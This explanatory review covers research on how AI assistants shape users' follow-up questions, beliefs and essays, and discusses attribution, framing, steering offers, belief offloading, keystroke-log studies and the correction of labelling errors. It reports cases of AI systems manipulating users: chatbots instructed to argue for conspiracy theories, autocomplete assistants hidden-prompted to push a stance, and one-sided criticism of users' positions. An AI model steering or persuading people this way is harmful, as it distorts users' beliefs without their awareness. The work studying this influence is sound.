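# Explainable-AI methods for showing how language models shape a user's line of inquiry

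## What it means to explain a user's line of inquiry

Explainable AI is research that tries to explain what AI systems do in terms people can follow. Much of the recent work concerns language models, the programs that generate replies in assistants such as ChatGPT. A typical study starts with something a model wrote and works backwards. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, groups the methods by where the explanation comes from: the words and sentences of the input, the knowledge inside the model, or the samples that shaped it in training. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built a model that can trace any stretch of its output to input words, human-readable concepts and training data. This kind of tracing is called attribution, which means assigning a share of an outcome to particular earlier messages, passages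 or features.

People use assistants to think. They ask a question, read the answer, ask another, and may end up with a different view or a different question from the one they started with. Explaining that change means treating the model's output as a possible cause and the user's next question, belief or revision as the outcome.

Researchers can't use most of their usual tools when they are explaining a user's line of inquiry instead of a model's output. They can delete a word from a prompt and rerun the model as often as necessary, or inspect the numbers inside it. They can't rerun a person under the same conditions, because the person remembers having answered. The person is also influenced by things no log contains, such as a relative's diagnosis or an article from last week.

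### A conversation about tiredness

In an invented conversation between a user (U) and an assistant (A), the user first asks, "Why am I so tired lately?" (U1). The assistant lists poor sleep, stress, low iron and thyroid problems as possible causes, and offers to go through the signs of an underactive thyroid (A1). The user accepts (U2), and the assistant lists the signs, including cold hands (A2). The user then writes, "My hands are often cold. Which thyroid test should I ask for?" (U3). The assistant names the TSH test, a blood test, and adds that low iron also causes cold hands (A3). The user decides to ask for both a thyroid test and an iron test (U4).

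Suppose the user also rates, out of 100, how strongly they believe the thyroid is the cause. The rating is 10 at the start, 20 after A1, 55 after A2 and 40 after A3. A belief trace is a series of ratings like this, taken from one person before, during and after a conversation. The wider inquiry trajectory is the sequence of the user's questions, stated beliefs and revisions, over one conversation or several. Here the user starts with an open question about tiredness, narrows to a request about the thyroid, and then broadens slightly. Sleep and stress, the first two items in A1, never come up again.

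The subject is a common one. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 users and found health to be the most frequent topic, at 10.1%. (They count in "turns", each a prompt together with its reply, so one of their turns is two messages. Other papers use the word for a single message.)

### How an answer can change the next question

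Epistemic influence is an effect on what someone asks, believes or counts as evidence, whether good or bad. An assistant's message can have such an effect by several routes, and the tiredness conversation contains five of them:

- Adding an idea: A1 brings up the thyroid, which the user had not mentioned.
- Framing it: A2 presents cold hands as a sign of thyroid trouble, when plenty of healthy people have them.
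- Ordering options: A1 puts poor sleep first and the thyroid last.
- Offering a next step: A1 offers the signs of an underactive thyroid, and not the signs of low iron.
- Leaving something out: A2 omits that low iron causes cold hands too.

A suggestion is anything the assistant puts forward that the user could take up, so the idea, the framing and the offer are all suggestions. The offer is also steering, which means proposing where the conversation should go next, whether or not the assistant intends to affect the user. These routes can lead the user towards different topics within one message. The order of A1's list favours sleep, while the offer at the end favours the thyroid.

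Framing has been studied the longest. Psychologists found decades ago that rewording a problem changes people's choices even when the options stay the same. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan et al., 2025) applied this idea to summaries by older models and found that about a fifth changed the sentiment of the source text. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash et al., 2025) tested the separate question of whether framing affects readers, in a study of 2,004 people who viewed mock search pages about debated health topics. Compared with a page without a summary, an AI summary stressing benefits made attitudes about a quarter of a standard deviation more favourable, and one stressing harms made them less favourable by about the same amount.

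A reply can also favor one side implicitly. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 220 contested questions. The researchers first forced each model to pick a side, then asked the same question afresh, posing as a user who leaned one way and wanted help thinking it through. When the user leaned against the model's pick, 46% of replies criticized the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the user leaned the same way. Of the replies that criticized the user's position, 85% did not state any view as the model's own. No users took part, so the study shows an opportunity for influence but doesn't measure how much users are influenced.

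The best evidence on ordering again comes from summaries. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people a product description, followed by an AI summary and customer reviews in either order, and asked for ratings at each stage. The AI summary moved ratings more when it came before the reviews, while the reviews had similar influence in either position. Xu and colleagues found a similar but weaker effect. A summary at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than one in the middle, but placement made no significant difference to people's intentions or their support for policies. These effects may differ in strength in a conversation, because the user replies between items.

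Suggested next steps are easier to observe in ordinary use. In Karnam and colleagues' logs, the share of conversations in which the user followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50%.

Omission is the hardest route to study because it leaves no text to examine. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) examines assistants that store a user's preference for short answers and then leave out items that matter to the user's decision. The measured effect on decisions was slight. A language model playing a non-expert reader made harmful plans in 20% of cases in the comparison condition and 23% in the worst of the other conditions. But the model could fill gaps from its own knowledge, which a human non-expert may not be able to do.

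### Sequence, dependence and cause

The statement "The assistant's answer led the user to ask about a thyroid test" can mean three different things, and most problems in this field come from treating evidence for one meaning as evidence for another.

| Claim | What it asserts about U3 | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | The user asked for a thyroid test after A1 and A2. | A complete log with the order of the messages |
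| Dependence | The user's request draws on the text of A1 and A2. | The wording on both sides, and enough about the user's earlier text and other sources to rule out a different origin |
| Cause | Without A1 or A2 as they stood, the user would have asked something else. | A comparison with what happens when the assistant's message is different |

Any chat log shows sequence, but dependence is harder to establish. A researcher can directly observe uptake, the appearance of a suggestion's content in what the user later writes or asks, whatever caused it. "Thyroid" in U3 is uptake from A1. It is good evidence of dependence because the user had not used the word before, but a user whose sister takes thyroid medication might have thought of it alone. Provenance, a record of where each part of a text or conversation came from, helps to settle such cases if the software kept one.

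"My hands are often cold" is harder to classify. The phrase matches A2, but it reports a fact about the user's body that was true before the conversation began. A2 could at most have changed whether the user thought the fact worth mentioning. A method that compares wording could reasonably classify the sentence as borrowed, and a doctor reading the log could reasonably classify it as a symptom.

Dependence also doesn't establish cause. The user may have taken the word "thyroid" from A1 but already have been about to look up thyroid symptoms that evening. A1 can also influence what the user asks without any dependence. If A1 had left out low iron and the user had therefore never asked about it, nothing in the user's text would show the omission. Madsen and colleagues make a related point about models. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect information in a model's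 internal state. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it.

A causal claim also needs an alternative to compare against. If Y(a) is what the user does after message a, and Y(b) is what the same user would have done after some alternative b, then the effect of a rather than b is the difference between Y(a) and Y(b). For A1, b could be the same list without the offer, the same list with an offer about iron, or no answer at all, and each gives a different effect. Only Y(a) is observed, while Y(b) is the counterfactual, meaning what the user would have asked, believed or written if the assistant had said something else. The belief trace doesn't contain Y(b). It records a rise from 20 to 55 across A2, but the user might have reached 35 just by thinking about the thyroid for another minute, in which case A2 would account for only 20 points of the 35-point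 rise.

Random assignment gets around this problem for groups. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. In the first experiment, with 1,092 participants, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. Because assignment was random, the gap of nearly 26 points is an effect of the instruction. Every participant had a persuasive conversation, so estimating how much each instruction contributed to the gap relies on earlier studies, in which people who talked to the chatbot about something unrelated barely changed their minds. The experiment also measured the effect of whole conversations, so it cannot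 identify which message changed people's beliefs.

When such an experiment isn't possible, researchers sometimes use a simulated user, a model that plays the user, to rerun a conversation with changes. The findings apply only to the simulated user until someone checks them against people.

Users' own accounts of what influenced them are unreliable. Participants in the experiment by Wang and colleagues consistently rated customer reviews as more helpful than AI summaries, even though the summaries sometimes had more influence on their ratings. The outcome a researcher chooses to study also matters. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, point out that someone may reach the same decision after reading an AI response but hold it with more or less confidence. In the tiredness conversation, the belief weakens between A2 and A3 while the user's plans grow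 from one test to two, so a study of beliefs would describe A3 quite differently from a study of actions.

### Handing over the forming of beliefs

In psychology, cognitive offloading means relying on something outside the head, such as a notebook or a phone, to save mental effort. Language models let people offload much larger tasks, with measurable harms. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) supports the claim in its title with a series of randomized trials. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) argue in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* that people can hand over beliefs as well as tasks. They define belief offloading as using outside resources, intentionally or not, to form, maintain or revise a belief.

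Guingrich and colleagues set three conditions: the person comes to hold the belief at least partly because of the system's output, then reasons or acts on it, and the belief lasts, guiding them later and in other settings. They call the first condition "uptake". It is a causal claim, so establishing it takes much more than finding the model's words in the user's text. They specify that the belief must depend on the output and not merely coincide with it. They also say this can be true even when the person feels they made up their own mind, which is another reason not to rely on self-report.

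They contrast offloading with delegation, where someone has the assistant do the research but makes the decision themselves ("research this; I'll decide"). By U4, the tiredness conversation looks more like delegation, because the assistant has collected possibilities and two blood tests will help to decide between them. If the user had stopped at A2, skipped the tests and spent the next months blaming every bad day on their thyroid, it would look like offloading.

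Guingrich and colleagues first say that all the definition's conditions must be met, then allow that a case may already qualify on the first two. This inconsistency matters for measurement, because testing the strict version requires data from weeks or months later, while a case can meet the loose version in an afternoon. The strict version seems more useful, because almost any advice that persuades someone to act would meet the loose one. No measurements support the framework yet, and Guingrich and colleagues list as an open question whether any marker predicts which beliefs will last.

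### Why influence is not a fault in itself

A3 also influences the user, though less than A2 does if the ratings are accurate. Most people would call this influence helpful, since A3 raises the possibility of low iron, the user's belief in a thyroid problem drops by 15 points, and the user plans a second test.

In the conspiracy experiments, similar conversations moved people towards false beliefs or away from them depending on one instruction. When Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate arguments, the rise in conspiracy belief shrank by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while the fall stayed near 11. The harmful conversations differed from the useful ones largely in whether their claims were true. Users' approval was a poor guide to which were harmful. In the first experiment, people who heard the case for a conspiracy rated the arguments as stronger and reported learning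 more new information than people who heard the case against it.

An assistant that didn't steer users toward a position of its own wouldn't be neutral either. Pradhan and colleagues found that three of their six models mostly followed whatever position the user brought to a policy question. They note that a user of such a model can become more confident without encountering any new considerations, which is also an epistemic influence.

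Broader assessments identify both risks and benefits. The abstract of *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) warns of persuasion, cognitive offloading and feedback loops that narrow what people and models draw on, but also calls AI a possible "unprecedented lever for improving epistemics". *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) credits AI agents with closing gaps in people's knowledge, but warns that an agent that solves problems before a person has put them into words could weaken the habit of noticing what one doesn't know and forming a question about it. A1's offer is a small example of this. It spared the user from deciding what to ask next, and whether that helped depends on what they would have asked.

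An influence analysis can therefore estimate how much A2 changed a belief without showing that the influence was improper. Judging that also requires the medical facts, some idea of what the user wanted from the conversation, and a standard for acceptable influence.

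## Tracing AI suggestions into what people write

A text editor can record more evidence of AI influence than most chat logs, which hold only what the user chose to send. It can also store every keystroke, every suggestion that appeared and every sentence the writer typed and then deleted. Some tools, such as HaLLMark, keep records of AI use for the writers themselves. Asking writers afterwards is less reliable. *Who Asked for This?* (2026), a paper on provenance in AI-assisted writing, cites evidence that people later misremember whether ideas came from themselves or from the AI, especially when both worked on the text.

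*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) used editor logs to follow suggested ideas into finished essays. The logs came from an earlier experiment, described in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), in which 1,506 people wrote at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3 autocomplete assistant with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. The researchers chose the stance at random for each writer.

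### From keystrokes to topics

The method has five steps:

1. Log the session. The editor requested a suggestion whenever the writer paused for three-quarters of a second, and showed it in grey after the writer's own text. Writers accepted it word by word with the tab key. The software stored what they typed, what they saw and what they accepted.
2. Cut up the text. Bhat and colleagues call the text between two pauses a "writing burst", and they paired each burst with the suggestion that followed it. The control group saw no suggestions, so they cut its essays into sentences instead.
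3. Draw up a list of topics. GPT-3.5 Turbo proposed up to three topics for each sentence in 30% of the text. Software grouped the several thousand results into 40 clusters, and two researchers merged and split these by hand until they had 20. Anxiety and depression, for example, became "mental health".
4. Label everything. GPT-4o divided the bursts and suggestions into segments and gave each segment a topic. The researchers dropped segments that fitted none. After checking 166 of these by hand, they put the material on missing topics at 4.7% of the dataset.
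5. Compare. For each topic, they set the amount the assistant suggested against the amount the writer wrote, first for the whole essay and then only for words the writer had typed.

A short invented session, with an assistant that is critical of social media, shows what the labels capture.

| Order | Text | Source | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Social media takes up a lot of my evenings." | Typed | Addiction and distraction |
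| 2 | "Many people can't put their phones down." | Suggested, rejected | Addiction and distraction |
| 3 | "I can stop whenever I like, though." | Typed | Addiction and distraction |
| 4 | "Teenagers are often bullied online." | Suggested, accepted | Bullying |
| 5 | "It happened to my cousin." | Typed | Bullying |

The topics of bullying and addiction each have one suggestion, but bullying has five accepted words and five self-written ones, while addiction has no accepted words and 16 self-written ones. The self-written count matters more, because accepted text is automatically about the suggested topic.

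Topic labels pick up connections that other measures would miss. The third line shares no wording with the suggestion before it, and opinion labels would put the two on opposite sides. But 20 topics cover most of what anyone says about social media, so a writer and an assistant will often raise the same topic by coincidence.

### Results from 1,291 sessions

After removing damaged and unusual records, Bhat and colleagues had 423 sessions with the positive assistant, 406 with the critical one and 462 with none. On average, writers with an assistant took about 31% of their text from its suggestions. They saved only about 7% of their time, taking about 250 seconds compared with 269 for people writing alone.

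Participants spent some of the missing time reading suggestions, which were on screen for about 110 seconds per session. The researchers simulated when suggestions would have appeared to the control group, given its natural pauses, and got 72 seconds. They treat the difference of roughly 40 seconds as the minimum time spent evaluating suggestions.

Topics that the assistant suggested more often took up more of the essays, including the parts that writers typed themselves:

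| Measure | Final text | Self-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in a topic's share of the text for each one-point rise in its share of suggestions | 0.64 points | 0.24 points |
| Extra words on a topic for each suggestion about it | 4.43 | 1.95 |
| Odds ratio for writing anything on a topic after seeing at least one suggestion about it | 3.97 | 1.65 |

The first row comes from a line fitted through 40 points, one for each topic in each of the two assistant groups. For example, in the critical group, the topic of addiction and distraction accounted for 18.6% of the suggestions and 14.5% of the final text, and self-written passages about it came to 7.5%.

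Odds ratios are easy to misread because they multiply odds rather than probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. An odds ratio of 3.97 raises those odds to 0.44, which is a probability of 0.44/1.44, or about 31%, roughly triple the original chance. A 50% chance would rise to only 80%. For self-written text, an odds ratio of 1.65 takes a 10% chance to about 15%.

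In the second row, writers typed 1.95 of every 4.43 extra words themselves, or 44%. If these associations reflect influence, a tool that highlights only accepted text would miss nearly half of that influence.

### What writers recalled during replays

Logs can't record what someone was about to write when a suggestion appeared. To find this out, Bhat and colleagues recruited 19 new participants, randomly assigned each a positive or critical assistant, and interviewed them on Zoom right after they finished writing. The interviewer used a tool to replay each session from its log, pausing at moments such as the arrival of a suggestion to ask what the participant had been thinking and planning to write.

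From the interviews they describe a process with three stages, which they call reactive writing:

- Attention capture: the suggestion appears while the writer is pausing to think, and the writer starts reading. One participant said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."
- Agreement-governed inclusion: the writer asks whether they agree with the suggestion, which takes less effort than working out what they think. Many accepted anything that didn't contradict them. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but kept accepting criticisms because "they weren't wrong".
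- Post-hoc personalization: the writer adapts the text, trims it or adds an example from their own life, and usually keeps the underlying idea. The line about the cousin in the invented session is this kind of addition.

Participants mostly felt in control throughout, since they could reject or edit the assistant's suggestions. But they could only choose among the ideas it offered. One said they wouldn't have thought of misinformation and hate speech without the suggestions.

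Rejected suggestions also affected what people wrote. One participant who disliked social media had the positive assistant. Its suggestions made them want to argue back, so they wrote about the same points from the opposite side. A second participant described the same urge. An earlier study, *How Problematic Writer-AI Interactions (Rather than Problematic AI) Hinder Writers' Idea Generation* (Umarova, Wise and colleagues, 2025), also combined logs with replays. It describes a student writing about climate change who got an awkward autocomplete suggestion about efficient road networks. The student wondered what it meant rather than accepting or dismissing it straight away, then looked into city planning and took the essay in that direction.

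Almost all the evidence for this route comes from interviews. The table's figures for self-written text count every suggestion a writer saw, accepted or not, so they mix counter-arguments with elaborations on accepted text. Bhat and colleagues could separate the two by limiting the analysis of self-written text to topics where the writer accepted no suggestions.

Accepting a suggestion doesn't always mean agreeing with it. The participant who argued back also accepted a few suggestions, partly to explore how the tool worked, while thinking about how to delete them. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) reports a one-week trial of an assistant that offers higher-level help unprompted. Writers in that trial also engaged with suggestions at different levels of commitment. A log that records only "accepted" or "rejected" doesn't capture these differences.

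The interviews also depend on memory and awareness. A replay reminds people what was on the screen, but they still have to reconstruct what they were thinking, and they may not have noticed some of the influence. In the original experiment, only about a third of the people whose assistant shared their view, and about a fifth of those whose assistant opposed it, said the assistant had inspired or changed their argument.

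### Who raised the topic first?

The assistant continues what the writer has just typed, so the writer and the suggestions influence each other. In the invented session, the writer mentions lost evenings before the assistant suggests anything about phones. Bhat and colleagues add up suggestions and text over the whole session, so they would count the nine words of that first sentence as uptake of a suggestion the assistant hadn't made yet.

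This must have happened often in the real logs. While building the assistant, Jakesch and colleagues found that its continuations followed the writer's opinion if the writer argued strongly enough. They added a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to keep the assistant on its assigned side. Even so, 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported that side, compared with only 62% of its completions of sentences the writer had begun. Some writers steer the assistant on purpose. In the study by Umarova and colleagues, one participant said, "So I baited the AI," knowing that it wouldn't suggest anything on a new subject until they typed something about it.

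Two other things could raise the figures even if the suggestions had no influence. First, some topics are popular anyway. Both assistants often suggested contact with friends and family, which many people would mention unprompted. Second, longer essays contain more words on most topics, and they also contain more pauses and so get more suggestions. Bhat and colleagues' regression formulas have no term for the topic or the writer, so they don't correct for either problem. The estimates of 4.43 and 1.95 extra words per suggestion seem particularly vulnerable to the effect of essay length.

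Researchers could partly fix this by using the timestamps in the logs to count only text typed after the assistant's first suggestion on a topic the writer hadn't already raised. This would still credit the assistant with some ideas the writer would have had anyway. One interviewee said the first suggestions were along the lines of what they were already thinking.

The randomly assigned stance gives a cleaner comparison. Writers with the positive assistant devoted more of their text to global connections and to friends and family, and those with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness. Random assignment makes their prior interests an unlikely explanation. The opinions in the essays moved too. People writing alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. Jakesch and colleagues report that the positive assistant made writers about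 twice as likely to argue that it is good, and the critical one about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. (These figures come from a logistic regression, so they may be odds ratios, in which case "twice as likely" overstates them.)

So the assistant's stance did cause changes in what people wrote about. The size of the effect on self-written text remains uncertain, because the slopes and odds ratios don't isolate the random part of the variation. Bhat and colleagues say the work is "not strictly causal". The same data could give a better slope if the line were fitted to the differences between groups, calculated for each topic as the positive group's share minus the critical group's share, in both the suggestions and the self-written text. A topic that is equally popular in both groups would then cancel out.

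Another way to rule out the writer's influence on the AI text is to choose that text before the writer starts. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) uses keystroke logs from an experiment that randomly assigned people either a human-written or an AI-written abstract to edit. However, this setup does not resemble an assistant that responds as people write.

### Chat and newer models

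The GPT-3 logs are old, and the assistant was deliberately extreme. Bhat and colleagues caution that a more neutral model, or one that interrupts less, might have weaker effects. Newer autocomplete studies don't necessarily resolve this question. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), GPT-4o received the essay topic but no instruction to take a side. This is closer to ordinary use, but it removes the random difference in content that made the older experiment useful for studying topics.

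Chat changes what a log can show because the user has to ask for help, may read several paragraphs before typing anything, and copies text in by pasting. In *NIRVANA*, Jelson, Jang and colleagues (2026) recorded the keystrokes, conversations and pastes of 77 students writing an essay with a built-in version of ChatGPT that ran on GPT-3.5, and built a public replay tool.

Two ratios summarize each session. The Human Contribution Ratio is the share of words in the final essay that the student typed. The Human Edit Ratio is the share of all additions and deletions made by the student, counting every edit except pastes from ChatGPT. Suppose a student types 400 words, asks ChatGPT to polish them, deletes the draft and pastes in a 400-word revision. The contribution ratio is 0, because every remaining word was pasted. The edit ratio is 800/1,200, or about 0.67, because the student typed 400 words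 and deleted 400, and the paste added another 400.

Neither ratio measures whose ideas the essay contains. The polished essay scores 0 for contribution, although the student may have thought of every argument in it. The opposite error occurs among the 37 students Jelson and colleagues call Lead Authors, who kept little or no ChatGPT text. One of them pasted in the assignment, took ideas from the reply and then wrote the essay independently. This student gets similar ratios to another Lead Author who used ChatGPT mainly for grammar, spelling and vocabulary.

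The same problem affects any measure that starts from accepted text. *MindCopilot* (2026) proposes scores for how much of a suggestion writers accept and how much effort they spend editing it. These scores are useful for judging an assistant, but they don't cover ideas taken from rejected suggestions. In *Ai.llude*, Zhou and Sterman (2024) gave 27 creative writers deliberately disjointed suggestions made of four unrelated story ideas. The writers used them for brainstorming even when none of the suggested words stayed in the story.

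It is also harder to tell in chat whether an idea came from the user or the model. Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, randomly assigned 24 students to no, limited or unlimited access to a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Essays in the unlimited group were more similar to the chatbot's replies. But six of the eight students in that group began writing before they prompted the chatbot, and 36% of the group's prompts were for minor revisions. If a student pastes in a paragraph and asks for better wording, the reply will resemble the essay because the chatbot is rewording the student's text.

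*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports a more striking result from a larger sample. The researchers asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among those who relied on it heavily than among people without access. Light users wrote essays much like the control group's. However, people chose how heavily to use the model, and those with no strong opinion may have been the most willing to let it write for them. Random assignment supports comparing all 55 people with access to the 45 without, but the 68.9% figure includes only the heavy users from the first group.

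A chatbot can also influence an essay without offering any text for it. In *Thinking Is Not Writing*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 65 secondary-school students to either a chatbot that asked probing questions about their arguments or a more general tutoring chatbot. They instructed both chatbots not to write any of the essay. The amount of accepted text should therefore be close to zero, so the researchers looked for moments when a student discussed an idea in the chat and then revised the essay. Students who did this more often tended to improve their scores more. This is again an association, since students who are more engaged with the task may both revise in this way and improve more.

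Studies like this need a way to trace ideas through complete rewording. In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on paraphrased outlines of documents, so that it had to rely mainly on content rather than wording. They then had people write 50 stories from scratch, following outlines of stories by GPT-5.6 Sol. The detector flagged 68% of these stories as having AI ideas, while Pangram 4, a leading detector of AI wording, flagged 8%. This is good evidence that ideas from a recent model remain recognizable after a person has replaced all the words. The writers had been told to follow the outlines, though, so the result doesn't show how often people take up AI ideas when they are free to ignore them. The detector also judges only whether ideas look like an AI's in general, so it can't link a sentence to a particular suggestion.

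An approach from *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) could supply that link. The researchers gave a language model a human review of an academic paper and one sentence from an AI review based on that human review. They asked the model whether the sentence's idea followed fully, partly or not at all from the human review. The same method could be used to check whether a sentence the user typed follows from what the assistant had suggested up to that point. In the invented session, "It happened to my cousin" would probably count as partial, because the writer added the cousin to the assistant's suggestion about bullying. This test is stricter than checking for a shared topic, so it would filter out many coincidences. It would also miss most counter-arguments, since "I can stop whenever I like" doesn't follow from a claim that many people can't.

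## Tracing AI suggestions into the questions people ask next

Assistants often end a message with a question or an offer, such as "Would you like me to turn this into a weekly plan?" This is the easiest kind of steering to count because the user's next message usually shows whether they accepted the suggestion. These suggestions are only part of what leads a user from one question to the next, and finding the other influences requires other methods.

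### Did the user follow the offer?

Karnam and colleagues treated this as an entailment task. One text entails another if someone who read the first would conclude that the second is true. Here the premise is an assistant message followed by the user's reply. The hypothesis is a sentence stating that the user accepted the proposed next step or gave the information the assistant requested. GPT-4o chose one of three labels for each pair of messages:

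- Followed: the user accepted or answered.
- Not followed: the assistant proposed or asked something, but the user didn't go along with it.
- None offered: the assistant didn't propose or ask anything.

A conversation counts as followed if any pair in it does, and as not followed if it contains offers but the user took up none of them.

The tiredness conversation would get these labels:

| Assistant's message | User's reply | Label |
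|---|---|---|
| A1 offers to go through the signs of an underactive thyroid | U2 accepts | Followed |
| A2 lists the signs | U3 asks which thyroid test to get | None offered |
| A3 names a test and mentions low iron | U4 settles on two tests | None offered |

The user's belief rose most across A2, from 20 to 55, but the method labels that pair "none offered". It checks only for offers and requests at the end of a message, so it misses the framing in A2.

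Karnam and colleagues also use the third label, "neutral", in an unusual way. They apply it to messages without an offer, whereas in most entailment tasks it means that the premise doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true. If a user ignores an offer and changes the subject, the right label is "not followed", but a model trained on the usual meaning might choose "neutral". That would undercount offers and overstate the share that users accept.

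### Results from 300 donated histories

Karnam and colleagues collected the conversations through data donation. Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to the personal data a company holds about them. The researchers recruited the 300 users through Prolific, a site for paid research studies, and paid them $5 to request their histories and donate them. Each user had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. The dataset, InVivoGPT, contains about 825,000 prompt-and-response pairs from December 2022 to January 2026.

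Recruitment started in 2025, so people wrote nearly all of these messages before they heard of the study. That is an advantage over WildChat, a larger public dataset whose users knew in advance that their conversations would be shared. However, the 300 participants are heavy users who were willing to hand over their chats, so they may not resemble other people.

| Label | Share of pairs | Share of conversations |
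|---|---|---|
| Followed | 18.3% | 30.1% |
| Not followed | 24.6% | 30.2% |
| None offered | 57.1% | 39.7% |

The followed share depends on how often ChatGPT makes an offer or request and how often users go along with it. ChatGPT made an offer or request in 42.9% of pairs (18.3% + 24.6%), and users went along with about 43% of these (18.3/42.9). If ChatGPT ended every message with an offer or request and users still went along with 43%, the followed share would rise from 18.3% to about 43% without users becoming any more compliant.

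The rise in followed suggestions, from about 11% to almost 50%, came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but Karnam and colleagues are inconsistent about what these percentages measure. Their introduction gives them as a share of conversations. A later passage first describes them as an average percentage of pairs, then as conversations, and refers to a graph of pairs per participant.

The conversation reading fits the rest of the paper better. According to the same passage, "none offered" remained the majority label throughout. If more than half of all pairs contained no offer and users had followed an offer in almost half, very few pairs could contain a declined offer. But declined offers outnumber accepted ones in the dataset as a whole.

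The share of conversations counted as followed can also rise just because conversations get longer. If users had an 18.3% chance of accepting an offer at every reply, 18.3% of one-reply conversations would count as followed, compared with 64% of five-reply conversations. Conversations with steering did get longer after GPT-4o. Karnam and colleagues suggest that successful steering encourages longer conversations, but longer conversations also give users more chances to accept an offer.

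Users followed an offer in 42.3% of conversations where they treated ChatGPT as a companion, 34.4% where they treated it as an assistant that carried out tasks, and 25.3% where they treated it as an advisor. Karnam and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to follow suggestions in personal or emotional conversations. However, roleplay made up 43.3% of companion use, and a story in which the model's replies repeatedly include "What do you do next?" would produce many "followed" labels without emotionally swaying anyone. No weighting of the three roles reproduces the overall figures for followed and not followed, perhaps because conversations that mix roles count more than once.

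### Clarifying questions and wrong labels

Suppose a user asks how much to eat, the assistant asks for their height, and the user gives it. The reply is labeled "followed", just as it would be if the user had accepted an offer of a shopping list they hadn't asked for. But the user who gives their height is still pursuing their own question. Separate labels for accepting an offer and answering a question would distinguish the two cases.

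Users disclosed personal data in about 60% of conversations where they followed a suggestion and about 40% of those where they declined. The study's broad definition also accounts for part of this gap, because giving the assistant the information it asks for is one of the two ways to count as following.

GPT-4o's steering labels are sometimes wrong. They matched the researchers' hand labels on 75% of the 262 pairs in 50 conversations. The researchers consider this close to the 83.4% agreement between human annotators, and conclude that people find such labelling almost as hard. But the 83.4% is Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance, while the 75% is raw agreement. If the three labels were as common in the sample as in the full dataset, chance agreement would be about 42%. The humans would then have agreed on about 90% of pairs, and GPT-4o's kappa would be only about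 57%.

Errors like these can bias the followed share as well as add noise. The size of the bias depends on two properties of the labeller. Sensitivity is the share of truly followed pairs that it labels as followed, and specificity is the share of all other pairs that it correctly labels as something else. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on labelling by language models, starts from this equation:

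observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

The first term is the pairs correctly labelled as followed and the second is the false alarms. Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Karnam and colleagues don't report the sensitivity or specificity of the steering labels, so any correction has to assume them. If sensitivity is 0.8 and specificity is 0.9, the observed 18.3% becomes 0.083/0.7, or 11.9%. In 1,000 pairs, users would have followed about 119 offers. The labeller would correctly mark 95 of these as "followed" and wrongly mark 88 other pairs, so nearly half of its 183 "followed" labels would be mistakes.

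The result is very sensitive to specificity, because most pairs are not followed and even a low rate of false alarms produces many of them:

| Assumed specificity (with sensitivity at 0.8) | Corrected share |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 17.7% |
| 0.90 | 11.9% |
| 0.85 | 5.1% |

At a specificity of 0.80, the corrected rate is negative, because false alarms alone would have produced more than 18.3%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating sensitivity and specificity from a hand-labelled sample. The 262 pairs could serve as that sample, but if about 12% were truly followed, the sensitivity estimate would be based on roughly 31 cases.

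*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the labeller is weak, because its denominator is then close to zero. It also points out that reusing one set of error rates for different models assumes that the labeller is equally accurate on all of them. If it is not, the rise after GPT-4o could partly reflect labelling errors. Suppose users followed the model's offer in 10% of pairs both before and after, but the labeller's specificity fell from 0.95 to 0.85 because the newer model's offers were harder to classify. The observed share would rise from 12.5% to 21.5% with no change in behaviour.

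Errors also accumulate over a conversation, because a single false positive is enough to label it as followed. With a specificity of 0.9 and independent errors, a conversation with five replies and no accepted offers has a 41% chance of getting that label. The figure of almost 50% could therefore be considerably too high.

### Counting new concepts

A measure based on concepts can detect influence that involves no offer. It takes the concepts in a message that the user hasn't mentioned before and asks how many the assistant had already raised:

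concept uptake = new concepts the assistant raised first / all concepts new to the user's messages

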